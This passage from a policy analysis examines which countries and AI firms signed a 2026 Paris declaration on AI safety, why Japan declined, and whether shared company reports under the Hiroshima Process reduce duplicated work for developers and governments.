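| Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone | Yes | No | Yes |
| United States | Yes | No | No |
| Sakana AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google, Meta | Not named | No | No |

The Dutch list is almost certainly wrong about Japan, whose government said it had not joined. Its nine countries are France and the eight whose leaders attended, so someone may have copied the list of participants. The list may also be wrong about Britain and Sierra Leone, but that is less certain because the declaration remained open to new signatures. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), published after the Dutch page, still counted six signatory countries.

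The other companies on Canada's list are Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face and Synthesia. The French presidency described the declaration as the first to combine companies' commitments to a coordinated international response, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). This overstates the declaration's novelty, since sixteen companies had made similar promises in Seoul in 2024. Google and Meta signed in Seoul but not in Paris.

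The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration was weak, and Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared limits on risk. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* adds that nobody has explained how the signatories will enforce it.

### Why Japan stayed out

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the meeting that international cooperation was indispensable because attacks using AI and loss of control over AI would affect people across borders. She said countries shared the goal of safe frontier AI but could pursue it in different ways, including in how they supervised companies. She also wanted them to make better use of the Hiroshima Process, and offered to cooperate on risk assessment and information sharing, drawing on J-AISI's expertise. She promised that Japan would host an AI summit soon.

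The next day, Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, said Japan had not joined the declaration because the government was still considering its response and did not think it should prejudge a particular approach, ASCII.jp reported. France had sent the invitation only late the previous week, according to Jiji Press, which left ministries little time to study a text with legal implications.

Takaichi's remark about supervision suggests that the difficulty was the declaration's oversight requirement. The declaration commits its signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. Japan's current AI Act has no such system. On 9 November the working group was still two days away from discussing its first draft of the new duties with companies, and signing would have committed the government to some of those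 duties before that discussion. Japan may also have wanted to avoid choosing between France and the United States, though Kihara did not say so.

Japan's refusal is weak evidence that it opposes firmer rules, since the bill its government panel outlined later that month would bind companies much more than the Paris declaration. The refusal left Sakana AI in the odd position of having made promises in Paris that its government had not yet endorsed.

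### Would shared reports spare companies work?

Supporters of common reports and tests argue that companies waste time answering similar questions from many governments. If five governments each asked 40 questions, including 25 that all five asked, a company would have to write 200 answers. Answering the common questions only once would reduce that to 100. Companies could spend the saved time on testing, and officials could compare companies more easily.

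In Japan, Anthropic asked for its Hiroshima reports to count towards any legal duty. Governments have not promised this so far, and the OECD warns that taking part "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks". A company that has signed the EU's code of practice still has to send the AI Office a report on each new model, which can contain secrets that no company would publish. For now, a Hiroshima report may therefore be an additional task.

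Joint tests have not saved developers much work either, because the institutes used models they could get without the developers' help. The tests have been more useful for saving the institutes' own work. J-AISI, for example, would struggle to test a model in Kiswahili or Telugu, but it can now learn from partners who have tried.

Critics object that a company can describe its practices in flattering terms if nobody checks them. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 supports this objection, since describing its procedures each year did not ensure that its staff would use them well. The OECD analysed OpenAI's report among others, and the framework includes questions about incident reporting, yet the company was late to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

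Company reports have some use even when nobody verifies them. Once a company has publicly said how it handles incidents, journalists and officials can compare its conduct with the statement, and the company can't easily claim later that nobody told it what good practice was. Such comparison worked poorly in the Australian case because the agency did not know there was an incident to ask about.

The lack of checking also explains much of the duplication. Japanese and Canadian officials who cannot rely on a company's published answer each have to ask for the evidence again. If a trusted institute checked ten answers in each report against the company's records, others would have a reason to accept the remaining answers. The French and Dutch versions of the Paris declaration list verification among the areas that need urgent results, although the version on the Canadian prime minister's website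 omits the word.

UK AISI has the staff and contacts to check American developers, as long as the companies agree to open their records and the US government does not object. The American institute would be the obvious choice, but it no longer publishes its assessments, and the US government declined to join either the G7 statement or the Paris declaration.
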